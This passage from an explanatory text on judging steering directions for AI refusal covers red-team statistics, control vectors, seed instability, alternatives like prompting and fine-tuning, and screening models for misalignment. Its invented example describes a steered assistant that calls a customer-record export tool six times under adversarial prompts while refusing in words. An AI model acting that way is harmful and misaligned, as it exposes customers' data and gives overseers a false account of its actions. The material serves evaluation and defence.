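Even a test without failures is weaker evidence than it may appear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how far such a result should change someone's belief that the risk is acceptable. If the comparison is between a failure rate of 1% and a rate half as large, it takes 138 prompts without a failure to double the odds that the risk is acceptable, and 458 to raise them tenfold. By the same calculation, 300 such prompts raise the odds about 4.5 times.

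The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If an automatic judge detects only 80% of failures, the bound from 300 trials with no detected failures rises from 1% to 1.25%.

Syed used the rule of three to check a program that detects code in responses. The program made no errors on 60 responses that a person had labelled, so Syed put its error rate below about 5%. But the program had marked only 20 of those responses as free of code, so the upper bound on the share of such responses that do contain code is about 14%.

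### When one failure overrides good averages

At the lower dose, the transferred direction has met three of its four limits. The developer now runs 300 different adversarial prompts designed to make the assistant export customer records. The assistant exports none without steering, but with steering it calls the export tool six times, each time while refusing in words.

The measured failure rate is 2%, with an upper bound of about 4%, so the direction fails. Even one failure in 300 trials would have been too many, because the upper bound would have been about 1.6%. The developer would have needed 473 trials to show a rate below 1% with one failure.

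An average over all the requests would hide the fact that the assistant gives away customer records when steered. Without steering, the assistant complies with 500 of the 1,300 plain and adversarial requests combined, or 38%. With steering it complies with 266, or 20%, so it would appear much safer. The limit on exports must be applied separately, because fewer harmful answers elsewhere don't protect the customers whose records the assistant exports.

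The developer can't solve this by repeating the test until a run shows no failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, a run of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, and ten runs have about a 40% chance of including at least one such run. Unless the developer changes the system, all the runs count as one larger test.

Offering the steered assistant to only 5% of customers would reduce the number of exports but not prevent them. Srivastava accepts a restriction for a serious failure only if a safeguard outside the model has been shown to block that failure. Here the developer could remove the assistant's permission to use the export tool. They would then have to test the changed assistant, because the earlier results came from a different system.

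### Grounds for rejecting a direction

Any one of five findings is enough to reject a transferred direction for its intended use. Most of the examples are real, and several come from native directions.

| Ground for rejection | Example |
|---|---|
| Control directions work about as well | In all six of Syed's effective transfers, at least one control achieved half of the effect or more |
| No dose gives enough benefit within the limits | With a 1-point limit on lost ability, Raj found no usable dose for 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction |
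| A critical behaviour fails | The invented assistant exports customer records |
| The result changes with the seed, the prompts or the setting | Pinto found that some models need a different dose as agents than in chat |
| The tests are too small to exclude unacceptable harm | The invented test of 200 harmless requests |

If random control vectors work as well as the transferred direction, that is grounds for rejecting the direction, even if its effect is large, because the transfer is then unnecessary.

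Instability can also make a result look better or worse than it is. Whether Syed's native direction in Gemma passed depended on the seed, the number that determines which random vector the program draws. Choosing a favourable seed after seeing the results would be as misleading as choosing a favourable limit, so a developer should decide in advance how many seeds to run and how many have to pass.

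The setting includes the language, since side effects can be larger outside English. A direction that passes only in English may be usable for an English-only service if the developer can prevent its use in other languages.

Unlike the other four problems, a test that is too small leaves open the possibility that the direction is safe, but the developer has no grounds to approve it until someone runs a larger test. An earlier approval may also no longer hold if the developer fine-tunes the recipient again, because the recipient's activations may no longer match the map and the results for the old version are no longer good evidence about the new one.

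### The alternatives

A transferred direction that meets every limit may still be the wrong choice, because another method may do better. Suppose that in the invented case the native direction cuts harmful compliance by 33 points at the highest dose that meets every limit. A written instruction cuts it by 30 points and also meets every limit. The company should use one of these, since the transferred direction cuts compliance by only 24 points and fails the export test.

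For refusal, it usually makes sense to try a native direction first. Armstrong and colleagues found that a transferred direction can match the effect of a native one but saves no labelling. Transfer also requires access to the recipient's activations, and anyone with that access can look for a native direction in them.

The same study did find that transfer reduces the number of labels needed for two directions used to classify text. One scores answers to science questions, and the other distinguishes positive from negative reviews. The transferred science direction did as well as one built from about 25 labelled questions in the recipient model. The transferred review direction, with ten unlabelled reviews in the fitting data, was 9 points more accurate than one built from ten labelled reviews. Armstrong and colleagues never used either direction for steering, so these results do not yet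 show that transfer saves labels there.

A better argument for transfer is that the recipient may lack usable examples of the behaviour. Bonás and colleagues built directions from harmful tool calls, which well-aligned models rarely make. Qwen3.5-27B was the only recipient in which the transferred direction raised harmful calls more than the native one did. This is evidence that transfer can bring out a behaviour that is hard to find in the recipient, but here it made the model less safe. Neither method could reduce harmful calls in Qwen3.5-27B, because the model made none in the tests used to choose a dose.

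Syed recommends finding the direction in the model itself, subtracting it, and comparing the result with that of subtracting random vectors. If only the real direction reduces the problem, steering may be a suitable fix. If random vectors also reduce it, Syed suggests that the problem may be spread throughout the weights and need to be fixed in training.

Prompting needs no access to activations, and none of the steering methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* had both a stronger effect and fewer side effects than prompting. The study also tested fine-tuning, including LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B in English, on scales from 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained in four other languages.

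| Method | Intended effect | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Difference-of-means steering | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Prompting lowered relevance by 0.12 points for each point of intended effect, compared with 0.28 for LoRA, 0.58 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.84 for difference-of-means steering. The figure for ordinary fine-tuning comes from only 13 concepts, while the others come from 50. The ranking could also differ for refusal. A prompt or a fine-tuned model would have to pass the same adversarial tests as a steering direction.

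Fine-tuning makes more sense when training caused the fault. Syed cites BLOCK-EM, a method that prevents a model from learning certain internal features during fine-tuning. It reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, though only within one model architecture. However, a developer can't turn fine-tuning down or off as easily as a steering vector, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

A transferred direction that is too imprecise for control may still be useful for screening (checking models for signs of a problem without changing them). Syed considers this feasible between model families. On five pairs of models, transferred directions separated misaligned activations from normal ones with 77% to 90% accuracy.

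Those figures give limited reassurance. Accuracy was only 23% from Qwen to Gemma, with an interval from 4% to 97%, and 93% from Llama to Gemma, with an interval from 8% to 97%. Syed also fitted the maps on the same 115 prompts and tested only one misaligned model from each family. The accuracy therefore measures how often individual activations are classified correctly, not what share of unfamiliar models a screen would classify correctly.

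### Matching the evidence to the cost of an error

How precise a direction needs to be depends on what happens when it goes wrong.

| Use | Cost of an error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research on whether two models represent a behaviour alike | A false finding | Comparison with native and control directions |
| Screening models before fuller tests | Wasted tests, or a missed problem | Known error rates on new models, and further tests even for models that pass |
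| Changing tone or length in drafts that people check | Poor drafts | A usable dose and a behaviour panel that includes safety |
| Reducing harmful answers alongside other safeguards | Some harmful answers and wrongful refusals | Every limit met, including under adversarial prompts |
| Serving as the only safeguard against irreversible actions | Lasting harm | More than any study of a transferred direction has provided |

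Research carries little risk if nobody outside the laboratory uses the steered model. A transferred refusal direction that works is evidence that two models share a mechanism, even if the direction isn't good enough for a product. Controls matter as much here as in other uses, because without them the finding could be wrong.

For uses with other safeguards, Srivastava separates the chance of a failure from the chance that it causes harm:

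expected harm per request = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity

Suppose the company's assistant receives 1,000 adversarial requests for customer records a day, and a separate filter stops 90% of the exports it attempts. At a failure rate of 1%, the highest the tests could have failed to rule out, one export a day would still get through. At the measured rate of 2%, two would get through. If the company considers even one a day unacceptable, it needed a limit below 1% and more than 300 trials.

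The calculation is less useful for irreversible harm, because the average harm can be low even when one case is disastrous. For actions such as deleting records or sending money, Srivastava requires limits enforced outside the model. For example, the payment system might reject any transfer above a set amount. A steering direction could make attempts at such transfers rarer, but the protection would not depend on it.
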